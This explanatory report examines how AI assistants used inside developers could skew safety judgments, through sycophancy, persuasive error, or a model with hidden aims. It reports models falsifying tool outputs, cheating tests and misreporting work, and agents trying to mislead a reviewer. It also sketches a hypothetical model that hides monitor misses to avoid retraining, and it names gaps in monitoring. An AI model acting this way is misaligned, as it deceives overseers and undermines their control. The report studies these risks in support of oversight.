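# How AI Assistants Influence Their Developers' Safety Judgments and Decisions

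## How AI developers use their own models when they judge safety

Companies that develop large AI models also use them internally. Employees at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, use their company's models to write code, run experiments and analyse the results. Some of this work helps the company decide whether its next model is safe enough to release. If an assistant can change what those employees believe about safety, it can also change what the company does, with consequences for people outside it.

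A *safety judgment* is a belief about how dangerous a model is, or how well a safeguard works, that a developer's staff base a decision on. An example is "This monitor catches nearly every attempt to tamper with the logs." Staff cannot observe a model's danger or a safeguard's effectiveness directly, so they infer it from tests, records of how the model behaves in use, and one another's opinions. A model's output can now contribute to all three.

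### From a test to a release

To test a model's safety, a team picks a behaviour that would worry it, builds scenarios in which the behaviour could appear, and runs the model through them many times. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company's February account of the catastrophic risks its models pose, describes heavy use of scenarios with fresh prompts for each run. An assistant that drafts such scenarios affects which dangers the team looks for, and one that runs them affects what the records contain. The same report also describes Claude Opus 4.6, then the main model used inside the company, sometimes falsifying the output of tools that had failed.

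Developers may also use a model to grade the results. As a small part of a long argument that Claude Opus 4.6 probably has no dangerous goals, Anthropic wanted to show that its training does not reward a model for seeking power. Its researchers had an intuition that the training tasks were too narrow for that, but no precise definition of "narrow" to check them against. So they gave an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, the code for every training task and asked it to score each from 0 to 100 for the likelihood that it encouraged power-seeking or very broad goals. No task scored above 18, excluding a few on which the grader failed to run. Anthropic cited these scores as support for its argument. The prompt did not indicate which answer the researchers hoped for, but the footnote reporting the exercise gives no human scores for comparison, so a reader cannot tell whether the model's scores confirm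 the researchers' intuition or only reflect the same intuition.

Anthropic's system for checking its agents' work after the fact flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of them reach a person, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026). What staff know about their agents' conduct therefore depends a good deal on how software ranks the transcripts.

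The next step, interpreting the results, may be the one most open to influence. A bad result can mean a dangerous model or a broken test, and staff may ask an assistant which it is. Anthropic has used Claude to debug tests of Claude. Fixed tests also become less informative over time. In August 2026 Anthropic had less confidence in its assessment of an unreleased model than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in capability, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. Developers in that situation presumably have to rely more on softer evidence, including what staff say about the model after working with it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and reviews developers' safety claims, has doubts about such evidence. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) points to the difficulty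 of getting calibrated answers from surveys.

A developer reports its tests of a model and its safety findings in a *system card*, which it publishes with the model. Anthropic also publishes a *risk report*, in which it argues how much catastrophic risk its models pose, and expects to do so every three to six months. The February risk report draws heavily on system cards. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic cites the August risk report to explain why it now rates the risk from misaligned models "low", up from "very low". Because each kind of document draws on the other, a sentence that an assistant had made slightly too reassuring in one could affect later ones.

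Reviewers may stop a developer's own model from distorting its safety judgments. When Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, two other employees reviewed it and METR reviewed it independently. Anthropic let an internal Stress-Testing Team see the passages it withheld from the public version of its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview. Review would give less protection if the reviewers asked the same assistant that the writers used, because they may well get the same wrong answer.

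People give the final approval. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states that people still judge which results to pursue and decide whether to "scale, pause, or deploy systems". But an executive who approves a release mostly reads what others have written, so any errors made in earlier steps carry over into the decision.

An assistant could also help to draft the documents that guide safety judgments. A safety policy defines which results would be too dangerous to accept. A *model specification* sets out how a model should behave (Anthropic calls its own a constitution), and so determines what counts as misbehaviour in a test. An assistant could also advise managers on whether a delay is justified. These uses are possible but not documented, since the two companies' accounts of internal use deal mainly with code and experiments. OpenAI found that high-level planning makes up a minimal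 fraction of what its coding agents write. This is only mildly reassuring, because the measure counts tokens, the fragments of text that a model produces, and a one-paragraph answer to a question of strategy uses very few of them.

A model's advice can also be good. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a test on 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour in an open-ended investigation. Claude models proposed a next step based on the work up to that point, and another Claude model with access to the session's outcome compared each proposal with the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the comparisons, and the best of April 2026 won 64%. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20%. A researcher therefore has reason to listen to the assistant, but would need to know already whether their own next step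 is a detour or a good choice.

### How much of the work the models do

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. For this figure, Anthropic counts lines that reach production and that it can trace to Claude. Its leaders have publicly given a higher figure, 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

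Code is only part of research, and in September 2026 Anthropic added a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company built the index from internal work records, such as Slack messages, and rated tasks on a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI. At the level "collaborates", AI does large chunks of a task under close human direction. At "leads", it completes most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reported in *AI is now building AI* (2026) that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, and that more than 90% of the work was at "collaborates" or higher. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area measured.

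OpenAI announced in the same month that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It uses the term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. OpenAI found that people still intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

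The companies report all these figures about themselves, and models do some of the measuring. A Claude judge decides whether a coding session at Anthropic succeeded, and OpenAI uses an automated classifier for the same purpose. The one substantial outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and staff told METR they used AI mainly as an assistant, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot verify much of this.

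A larger problem is that figures such as the percentage of merged code measure how much work Claude does, not how much it influences anyone's beliefs. An engineer may have Claude write ten thousand lines of code without changing her mind about whether it is safe, while a manager may change his mind after asking it one question about a test result.

Indirect evidence, none of it specifically about safety judgments, suggests that staff at AI developers now have fewer chances for a second person to look at a problem and object. Setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% of interactive AI sessions at Anthropic in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, and a study of the company's staff found human attention becoming a major limitation, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* (2026). Staff also seem to consult each other less, at least on technical problems.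 At OpenAI, several teams that held office hours for stuck researchers saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. An Anthropic employee called each favour asked of Claude instead of a colleague "a lost bid for human collaboration".

### Agreement, error and aims

An assistant could skew a safety judgment in several ways, and they call for different remedies.

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. The resulting error follows the user's opinion, so a user who leaned the other way would have received the opposite answer. *Persuasive error* occurs when a model is wrong for reasons unrelated to the user's opinion, but explains its answer well enough to convince. A *motivated model* has an aim its developer did not intend, such as avoiding modification, and this aim shapes its outputs. Its errors would tend to serve that aim, and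 they might appear only where they matter.

Anthropic's definition of sabotage includes a model altering the results of safety research, whether inadvertently or in pursuit of a dangerous goal. The February *Risk Report* describes how a model might deliberately make small misrepresentations in research results, which compound until staff come to trust a safeguard that the model later exploits. The report found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. In simulations, however, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues have observed models mislabelling transcripts to influence what happened afterwards.

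A model's output can make a judgment go wrong only if a person accepts it. *Persuasion* is a change in someone's belief or choice caused by a model's output, whether or not the model aims for that change. *Overreliance* means accepting a model's output when it is wrong, or checking it less than its reliability warrants. Overreliance can happen without persuasion. For example, an analyst who pastes a model's table of results into a report without reading it can introduce an error without forming any belief about the results.

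### An invented release decision

Suppose a developer wants to release a new model that its staff have already been using for some weeks. (Anthropic deploys its frontier models internally before releasing them.) One safeguard is a monitor meant to catch the model if it tampers with a customer's logs. The company's policy requires the monitor to catch at least 95% of staged attempts. If it catches fewer, the company delays the release by a month for repairs.

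The team stages 400 attempts. The monitor catches 372 and misses 28, a catch rate of 93%, so the release should wait. But 12 of the 28 misses come from runs in which the test software behaved oddly. They are real misses, though confirming this takes an hour or two of reading logs. If the evaluation lead discards them as broken tests, 16 misses remain among 388 attempts, the catch rate rises to 95.9%, and the team releases the model.

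A sycophantic assistant reinforces what the lead already hopes is true. She writes that the twelve runs look like test faults and asks whether she is right. The assistant agrees and gives reasons. It would also have agreed if she had written that they looked like real misses.

Suppose instead that she has no view and asks an open question. The assistant reads the logs, finds a timeout in the test software and explains clearly how a timeout could produce all twelve odd runs. The timeout did happen, but it did not invalidate any of the runs. She follows the explanation, finds no gap in it and drops the runs. Wording her question more carefully would not have prevented this mistake, though a colleague going through the logs might have caught it.

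A motivated model could mislead her without persuading her of anything. If the assistant were itself the model awaiting release, and had somehow acquired an aim of avoiding further training, it could sort the 400 transcripts before she saw them and mark the twelve misses as catches. She would then see 384 catches in 400, or 96%, and no odd runs to question. If she reread twenty of the supposed catches at random, she would have slightly less than an even chance of finding any of the false ones.

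After that, the versions proceed in much the same way. The system card gives the catch rate as about 96%. In the first two versions, it may also mention the excluded runs, unless the assistant cuts that sentence when someone asks for a shorter draft. The reviewers check that the rate is above 95%. The executive who approves the release asks the assistant whether any open issue would justify a month's delay, and the assistant bases its answer on the system card.

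The skew changes the decision in this story because the true catch rate was just below the threshold. If the monitor had missed 80 attempts, discarding twelve would have raised the catch rate only from 80% to 82.5%, and the developer would still have delayed the release. If it had missed only 15, the developer would have released the model whatever staff believed about the odd runs. In general, if the true rate is *q*, the policy's threshold is *t* and the skew adds *b*, the decision changes only when *q* < *t* ≤ *q* + *b*. Otherwise, staff hold a false belief but make the same decision as they would without it.

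Real thresholds are seldom this neat, which probably makes them easier to cross by interpretation. Anthropic's safety policy has one for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi, 2026) quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought the company appeared to have crossed it already. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, replied to METR's findings that it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the research, and promised the company's own analysis of where it stands against the policy. When a threshold is just a phrase, a well-argued paragraph from an assistant could settle whether the evidence meets it.

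A safety judgment can also change without visibly affecting what a company does. Axios noted that Anthropic did not broadly slow development when it raised its misalignment rating in August. But the effect may come later. In the invented case, another team at the developer might take the 96% figure from the system card six months later and rely on the same monitor for a much more capable model without repeating the 400 attempts.

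## How honest but flawed assistance can make a model look safer than it is

In the hypothetical release decision, an honest mistake about a timeout was enough to raise the monitor's catch rate above the company's threshold. A developer that has models do much of its safety research will accumulate more such mistakes, and they may not cancel out.

Alignment research is the work of getting a model to pursue the aims its developer intended. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues, 2026) argues that if AI does most of this research, it could convince a developer that a dangerous model is safe, even if no model is trying to sabotage anything. All four researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. Their argument is based on the nature of the research and known failures of current models. They did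 not measure what any developer's staff believe.

### From single results to an overall assessment

Bowkis and colleagues picture AI development as a chain of models. The current model and a team of human researchers study the next one and produce an *overall safety assessment*, which combines all the evidence into an estimate of how likely the new model is to be safe. They call a model safe if it is not scheming, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The assessment could be a long risk report or one person's judgment. If the assessment is good enough, the developer deploys the new model, which then helps to assess its successor.

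The estimate also has to be calibrated. If a developer gives many models a 99% chance of being safe, about 99 in 100 of them should turn out to be safe.

How far staff can trust the estimate depends on the kind of work behind it. A *crisp* task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. A *fuzzy* task has no such criteria, though some fuzzy tasks are still easy to check, such as telling whether a photograph contains a bus. The argument concerns *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*, on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Deciding what an experiment implies about a model's safety is often one of these.

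Safety research involves more fuzzy work than it appears to. Even an agent that only runs tests makes judgment calls, such as which behaviours to look for and how to present the results.

The two fuzzy tasks that matter most for the overall assessment are judging whether the research measures the right thing and combining results that are not independent of each other. The first is necessary because a developer cannot put a possibly dangerous model where it could cause serious harm and wait to see what it does. Researchers instead study substitutes, such as honesty tests, signals from inside the model, or weaker models that they have deliberately made to misbehave. Someone then has to judge how much they can infer about the real danger from a good result on the substitute.

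Scientists in other fields have recovered from poor judgment. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a supposed medium for light waves, until the Michelson–Morley experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905 led them to abandon it. They could keep testing the idea at little risk. A developer that overestimates a model's safety, however, may discover the mistake only after deployment. This step in the argument is most convincing for models that could cause a catastrophe. Developers can often correct mistakes with today's models after release, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that these models' misaligned behaviour is often easy to catch.

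### Why reviewers might miss a model's errors

Human researchers make mistakes too, so the argument depends on reviewers catching fewer of a model's mistakes than of a human's. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect this, and the most important one concerns training.

Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their outputs, which makes highly rated kinds of output more common. Training discourages errors that raters notice, but an answer with an unnoticed error gets as much reward as a correct one, and perhaps more if the error makes the explanation neater.

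Suppose a hypothetical assistant makes 100 errors in every 1,000 research summaries. Fifty are arithmetic slips, and reviewers catch 90% of those. The other fifty are overgenerous readings of a test result, and reviewers catch only 10% of those. In total, reviewers catch 50 errors and miss 50. Suppose training then reduces each kind of error in proportion to how often reviewers catch it, leaving 5 slips and 45 overgenerous readings. Equally careful reviewers would now catch only 9 errors instead of 50, but they would still miss 41.

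The assistant now makes half as many errors, but the errors its reviewers can see have fallen by 82%, while those they can't see have fallen by only 18%. Staff who judge the assistant by the mistakes they find will trust it too much. If raters also prefer confident summaries, training could make overly generous readings more common, and the number of missed errors could rise.

Human researchers also learn what gets past reviewers. Bowkis and colleagues claim only that AI research is optimised for approval more than human research is. That seems likely, because approval directly shapes how a model behaves, but they do not estimate the size of the difference.

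A model may also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. An agent that writes a test for scheming might name the file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal its purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer may never check the file names. Anyone who noticed the problem could fix it in seconds.

Agents can also produce results faster than people can review them, which puts reviewers under pressure to hurry. A larger body of evidence has more hidden connections between its parts. And if copies of one model do the research, they may be more likely than a group of people to make the same mistakes, because they share the same training.

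The remaining reason is that future safety arguments may be too hard for any person to follow. This applies mainly to models far more capable than people, so it is a weak reason to worry about today's assistants.

The paper's evidence about current models supports only part of this. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Bowkis and colleagues also cite the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's observations of models overselling incomplete work. These examples show that models sometimes misreport work they cannot do properly, which is hardly honest but doesn't require a long-term plan. However, people caught these errors, and the coding tasks were crisp, so the evidence doesn't show how many subtler errors on fuzzy tasks get past reviewers.

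### Five favourable checks

Even if every individual result is correct, staff could still reach the wrong conclusion by combining the results incorrectly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give some evidence that a new model is not scheming. If all ten assume the same wrong theory of how models behave, they could all be misleading.

A small calculation shows how much this can matter. Start with even odds that a model is safe, then run five checks, all with favourable results. Each result is three times as likely if the model is safe as if it is unsafe. Statisticians call this a *likelihood ratio* of 3. If the checks are independent, each one multiplies the odds by 3:

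1 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243

If the five checks are independent, the odds that the model is safe are 243 to 1, a 99.6% chance. But if the last four repeat the first in different forms, they add no evidence, and the odds are only 3 to 1, a 75% chance. The chance that the model is unsafe is then 1 in 4 instead of 1 in 244, which is 61 times as high, even though staff see the same five favourable results.

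Real checks will usually fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an unsafe model can recognise all the tests and will behave in them exactly as a safe model would. Otherwise, the checks are independent and work as before. If *f* is the chance of this shared flaw and *n* is the number of favourable checks, the odds that the model is safe are:

1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/3ⁿ)

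With *f* at 10% and five checks, the odds are about 9.6 to 1, a probability of about 91%. More checks hardly help, because the odds can never rise above 1/*f*, which here is 10 to 1. A developer that required 95% confidence could not reach it with any number of these checks. It would need a check that does not share the flaw, or evidence that the flaw is less likely than 10%.

The amount of evidence an assistant produces is a poor guide to how confident staff should be. If one model designs the scenarios, grades the results and reviews the report, its blind spots may affect all three. Adding human reviewers helps less if they share the model's biases or rely on the same theory.

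Overlap is harmful only when staff miss it, since otherwise they can count five repeated checks as one. Bowkis and colleagues explain why staff might miss it. Groups of papers can depend on each other even when no two of them do. Dependence can also appear suddenly. If a new model learns to manipulate its own training, every result that assumed it could not do so becomes unreliable at once. To simplify the calculation, staff could ask an agent to pick out the few papers that matter most, but they would then have to trust its choice. Engineers who write safety cases can map dependencies with a Bayesian belief network. This may help with alignment research too, though presumably only with the dependencies that somebody has thought to include.

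### Plausible but worthless research

Alignment researcher John Wentworth made a related argument earlier, in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023). He compares a developer to the client in a comedy sketch who asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink. A client this ignorant cannot tell a real expert from a confident fraud. Worse, the client cannot tell when the work has failed, and so has no reason to try again.

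In one of his examples, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has proposed, and the model produces the sort of text that usually follows such a question. A colleague inspects the model's internal workings and correctly reports that it is not trying to deceive anyone. A manager then concludes that the answer must be reliable, but a model can give a wrong answer without trying to deceive anyone.

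In *The Case Against AI Control Research*, Wentworth (2025) argues that the most likely route to catastrophe begins when a company asks AI to work out how to make a superintelligent system safe. The AI produces "slop", work that looks fine at first glance but does not solve the problem. The team cannot safely test the proposal on a real superintelligence, so it accepts the work and goes ahead. In one version, the AI is sycophantic and comes up with clever arguments that the team's favourite ideas will succeed. Asking the AI to criticise its own proposal may not help, because it is much easier to find an argument that satisfies these researchers than to find a solution.

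Wentworth was criticising research on AI control, which aims to keep models from causing harm even if they are working against their developers. Buck Shlegeris, a leading advocate of that research, accepted Wentworth's account of its limitations but still thought that a substantial share of safety work should address deliberate subversion. They disagreed mainly about whether deliberate subversion or honest but flawed assistance is the larger danger.

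The most common reply to Wentworth is that checking work is easier than doing it. People who hire experts for jobs they could not do themselves can often tell whether the job was done well. A critical review posted under Wentworth's 2023 essay makes this point, which is strong where a proof or an experiment can settle the matter but weaker for long arguments about the future. *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025) recalls a 2021 debate between the alignment researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano over how suddenly AI would advance. Many people who followed it could not tell who was right. The reviewer also grants that an overconfident company might consult its own AI about alignment and then carry out the overconfident plan it suggests.

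If an assistant solved old puzzles in physics and made surprising predictions that came true, staff would have some reason to trust its safety research, but it could still be poor at judging safety. Training may reward the two kinds of work differently, because a testable prediction earns a reward only if it is correct, while a safety argument may earn one by fitting its raters' biases. The assistant could also make weak safety arguments without detecting their flaws, since a language model can reproduce an argument by following patterns in the text it learned from.

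An AI could be good enough at research to build a more powerful system without being good enough to make it safe, because capability is easier to test than safety. Researchers can train a model, run a benchmark and see whether the score went up. They have no comparable test of whether a model would be safe in situations too dangerous to create.

A stronger objection is that Wentworth's argument also applies to people. If nobody can tell good alignment research from bad, it hardly matters whether a person or a machine produced it. So the argument alone does not show that AI assistance makes safety judgments worse. Showing that requires the five reasons Bowkis and colleagues give, or similar ones. Consistent with this, Wentworth advises researchers to develop their own expertise in the difficult parts of alignment, because even partial understanding makes them better clients. A team that delegates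 all of that work may lose the chance to learn how to check it.

### Ten failures that researchers could measure

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested how well AI can do alignment research when success is measurable. The study came out of Anthropic's fellows programme and followed an earlier Anthropic experiment on using models to help align other models, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). This time, agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to make small open models less prone to ten unwanted behaviours, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

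For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method and trained the target model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the result on three to five benchmarks. On each benchmark, the score was the fraction of the gap to a perfect result that the method had closed:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

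The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions. The geometric mean falls to zero if any benchmark shows no improvement, so an agent could not succeed by doing very well on one benchmark and ignoring another. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities on three standard tests.

According to Anthropic's summary, the agents succeeded on all ten behaviours, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap. The leading methods also beat the untrained model on benchmarks the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing kept their gains on larger models. The methods also did better than the untrained model in almost every comparison in Petri, an automated audit that uses conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour from a model. This is good evidence that safety research done by AI agents can be useful.

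The comparison with people is weaker. Chen and colleagues paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods, with up to eight hours for each idea. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours the humans tackled. But the humans had one attempt each, while the automated result is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, which makes the automated method look better than it is. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison.

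Anthropic's summary also shows how much a reader's impression can depend on which results are presented. It reports that automated researchers closed 85% of the deception gap and human researchers 20%. The 85% is an average of the final results of several long runs, while the 20% is an average of single proposals from six people. The same page states that Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human proposal. All of these numbers may be accurate, but a manager who saw only the first two would probably have a much higher opinion of automated research than one who saw all three.

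The agents' success is limited evidence that they can make fuzzy judgments, because people made most of the important ones. People chose the ten behaviours and the rules. They also decided which benchmarks were good enough to use, which mattered because methods that an agent developed against only one benchmark did not generalise. Bowkis and colleagues expect this division of labour in the early stages of automation. The experiment shows that agents can do a great deal once people have set good targets. It did not test whether agents can choose the targets or judge what a high score implies about a model in use.

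Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit and seem to have become more careful about it. They titled the first version of their paper *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* and wrote that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". In the revised version, they dropped "reliably" from the title, added "well-characterized", and contrasted pre-specified benchmarks with open-ended human judgment. They also thanked Bowkis, among others, for feedback. The new wording is more accurate because people choose the benchmarks and a language model grades the answers on some of them.

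Parts of the study support the warnings about AI research. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods used the same published technique, so a hundred successes there would be weaker evidence than a hundred successes with unrelated methods. Claude Opus 4.8 was also the researcher, the monitor that approved each method's code, and the reviewer that confirmed suspected cheating.

The monitoring found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score. In eight cases, an agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden method. One planned to copy the form of a sycophancy benchmark and reasoned, "I can defend it as a generic pressure pattern". None of the eight reached the top three on a leaderboard. They are a small but direct example of a model shaping its work to get past a reviewer, although the reviewer was another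 model. The number of attempts that went undetected is unknown, but Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitoring caught most of them, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning.

A further experiment came closer to a real decision at a developer. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. The best of more than 50 attempts, made over about 60 hours, used only about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. But the agent was trying to improve the Petri result in this experiment, whereas Petri was an independent test in the main one. Chen and colleagues caution that the finding does not directly apply to overall alignment, and they did not check whether the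 gains in their study would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

Suppose a manager at Anthropic had to decide whether the cheaper method could replace part of the company's usual training. The manager could easily verify the scores of 65% and 72%, but would still have to judge whether the audit covers the dangers that matter, and might well ask Claude whether it does.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest two ways to test an assistant on that sort of question. One is to give agents the notes and code from research projects that finished after the agents' training data ends, then compare their conclusions with the original researchers' findings. The other is to use tasks that an expert can check easily but a non-expert cannot. Non-experts would review an agent's work, and the experts' answers would show how many of its errors the non-experts had missed.

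## How a model with aims of its own could steer its developer

The weaknesses that let an assistant's unintentional errors through would also help a model with aims of its own. Even a model too weak to escape from its developer's computers or do serious harm could leave the staff with a false belief about a safeguard or about the next model. If that belief lasts, a later and more capable model could do the harm.

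In the hypothetical release decision, for instance, another team might later rely on the same monitor for a much more capable model, by which time the first model may have been retired. The later model could cause harm without cooperating with the first or sharing its aim, if it is dangerous for other reasons and the company has less protection than its staff believe.

In its February 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic gives priority to sabotage that would make a later catastrophe much more likely, for example by raising its probability by 50 percentage points or more. The company reasons that an increase of 50 points would carry an expected harm about half that of the catastrophe. This estimate assumes the models have already had that influence, so a forecast must also multiply it by the chance that they will.

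### The added risk

Suppose that the chance of a later catastrophe is 4%. Suppose also that there is a 2% chance that today's model skews its developer's safety judgments badly enough to raise that figure by half, to 6%. If *p* is the original risk, *s* the chance of the influence and *r* the proportional increase, then:

added risk = *p* × *s* × *r* = 0.04 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.0004

The influence raises the total risk from 4% to 4.04%, an increase of 0.04 percentage points, or 1 in 2,500. A model with a 1 in 2,500 chance of causing the catastrophe directly would add about as much. The numbers are invented, and the result is only as reliable as the guess for *s*. If *s* were 20% instead of 2%, the added risk would be 0.4 percentage points.

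It helps to split *s* into the chance that the model attempts something harmful and the chance that the attempt succeeds despite monitoring and security. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), its April report on Claude Mythos Preview, estimates the two separately. A 10% chance of an attempt and a 20% chance of success give the 2% above. For a model that works through people's beliefs, success would also require that the false belief changes a decision. In the invented release case, the false belief changed the decision only because the monitor's true catch rate was close to the threshold.

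This calculation covers one model, but developers replace their models every few months. If five successive models each had a 2% chance of succeeding, and one success were enough, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%, and the added risk would be about 0.19 percentage points. This assumes the five models are independent. Because they would share much of their training, they are more likely than independent models to be all harmless or all suspect, which would make the true figure lower.

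The formula does not include the model's motive, so an honest mistake that had the same effect on the staff would add the same risk.

### Eight pathways, and one that is missing

A *risk pathway* is a route, named in a risk report, by which a model's behaviour could lead to a catastrophe. Anthropic named eight in February. We added the last column below to mark the pathways that could work by changing what people believe.

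| Pathway | What the model would do | Works through beliefs? |
|---|---|---|
| Diffuse sandbagging on safety-relevant R&D | Do somewhat worse safety research in general than it could | Yes, staff misjudge what a method can achieve |
| Targeted sabotage of safety-relevant R&D | Spoil particular pieces of safety research | Yes, staff trust a false result |
| Code backdoors to help future misaligned models | Leave hidden weaknesses in software | Hardly |
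| Poisoning the training data of future models | Plant material that shapes its successors | Hardly |
| Self-exfiltration and autonomous operation | Copy itself out of the company and run elsewhere | No |
| Persistent rogue internal deployment | Keep running inside the company without its knowledge | No |
| R&D sabotage within other high-resource AI developers | Spoil research at another company that uses it | Yes, at the other company |
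| Decision sabotage within major governments | Skew what officials decide | Yes, among officials |

The pathways differ in how often a model would have to misbehave. Diffuse sandbagging means doing slightly bad work on very many tasks, which gives reviewers many chances to notice a pattern, although they could easily mistake poor work for a lack of ability. Targeted sabotage might require only one false result, if an important decision depended on it.

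METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's separate sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, which uses the same eight pathways. For each pathway, Anthropic names the factors that reduce the risk and estimates their strength. It also makes four general claims that count against every pathway. In the February *Risk Report*, these are roughly that experience with earlier models and Anthropic's training methods give little reason to expect dangerous goals, that tests found no such goals, that the model could not have undermined those tests, and that it had limited ability to reason out of sight or complete long technical projects unaided. Most of the reassurance therefore comes from beliefs about the model, and much less from the difficulty of any particular pathway.

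Anthropic's definition of sabotage includes tampering with an organisation's decision-making as well as its computer systems, so it covers tampering with a developer's decisions. The only pathway specifically about decisions, though, is the eighth, which is limited to governments. It covers an official who asks Claude whether to postpone a new regulation, but no pathway explicitly covers an Anthropic manager who asks Claude whether to postpone a release.

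The two pathways on safety research come closest. The second covers the case where the model has falsified a monitor's catch rate that the manager relies on. It fits less well if the research is sound but the assistant slants its advice, for instance by dwelling on the downsides of a delay and passing quickly over an unresolved test result. The manager would then have read nothing false, and a colleague who checked the research would find no problems with it.

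The same mechanism could work on a developer's managers as well as on governments, and those managers probably consult the developer's models at least as often as ministers do. There are still reasons to treat governments separately, because their decisions affect more people and Anthropic admits that it knows less about how outsiders use its models than about use within the company.

Anthropic answers that a list need not be complete. In April it called its pathways "sufficiently representative" of the risks the report was meant to cover. One of the numbered claims in the August 2026 risk report is that the company's threat modelling is sufficient. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi (2026), rejects that claim in *Anthropic Risk Report*. He thinks the list is reasonable, but that ruling out eight dangers is weak evidence about a ninth when the same people chose the dangers and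 prepared for them. The evidence would be stronger if somebody else had drawn up the list and the company had not seen it in advance.

The answer still holds in part, because many unlisted routes would need the same abilities as the listed ones, above all the ability to pursue a plan for a long time without leaving traces. Evidence that a model lacks those abilities therefore counts against the unlisted routes too. But slanted advice seems to need less concealment than most of the other routes, because it looks like ordinary advice and the user asked for it.

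The choice of pathways also affects monitoring, because Anthropic's monitors look for anything that contributes to one of them. They also look for deception of the user, which should cover a lie to a manager but perhaps not a selective account in which every sentence is true. According to thezvi, the monitoring leaves out steps in which a model uses no tool, on the theory that such steps cannot be dangerous. An attempt to persuade somebody in conversation would be such a step, and he presumes that nobody would look at it. The monitors also lose real cases among the steps they do cover. A second stage of filtering cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but twice it also threw out most of the true alarms.

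### Where honest mistakes went

In February, Anthropic gave three explanations of why a model might commit sabotage. It might pursue dangerous goals persistently, pursue them only in some situations, or make "more innocent mistakes" when the stakes were particularly high. As thezvi observes, Anthropic had excluded honest mistakes by August. It made this change in its April update, where it said that its threat model does not cover them and removed the word "inadvertently" from its description of how a model might alter safety research.

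Anthropic's April update, however, counts any action that goes against Claude's constitution or is self-evidently undesirable, even if the added risk is only a side effect rather than part of a deliberate plot. For example, a model with no long-term aims might conceal a failed test run just to complete its task. This would count, since its developer may end up trusting a weak safeguard. In February Anthropic worried that models might "manipulate" decision-making, but in April it broadened this to "adversely influence".

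In February, the boundary included all three ways an assistant can skew a safety judgment. The new boundary still includes a motivated model and appears to include sycophancy, since Anthropic lists sycophancy beside deception and harmful power-seeking as a behaviour that would be misaligned if training had directly reinforced it. It excludes an assistant that makes an honest mistake about a timeout and explains it well.

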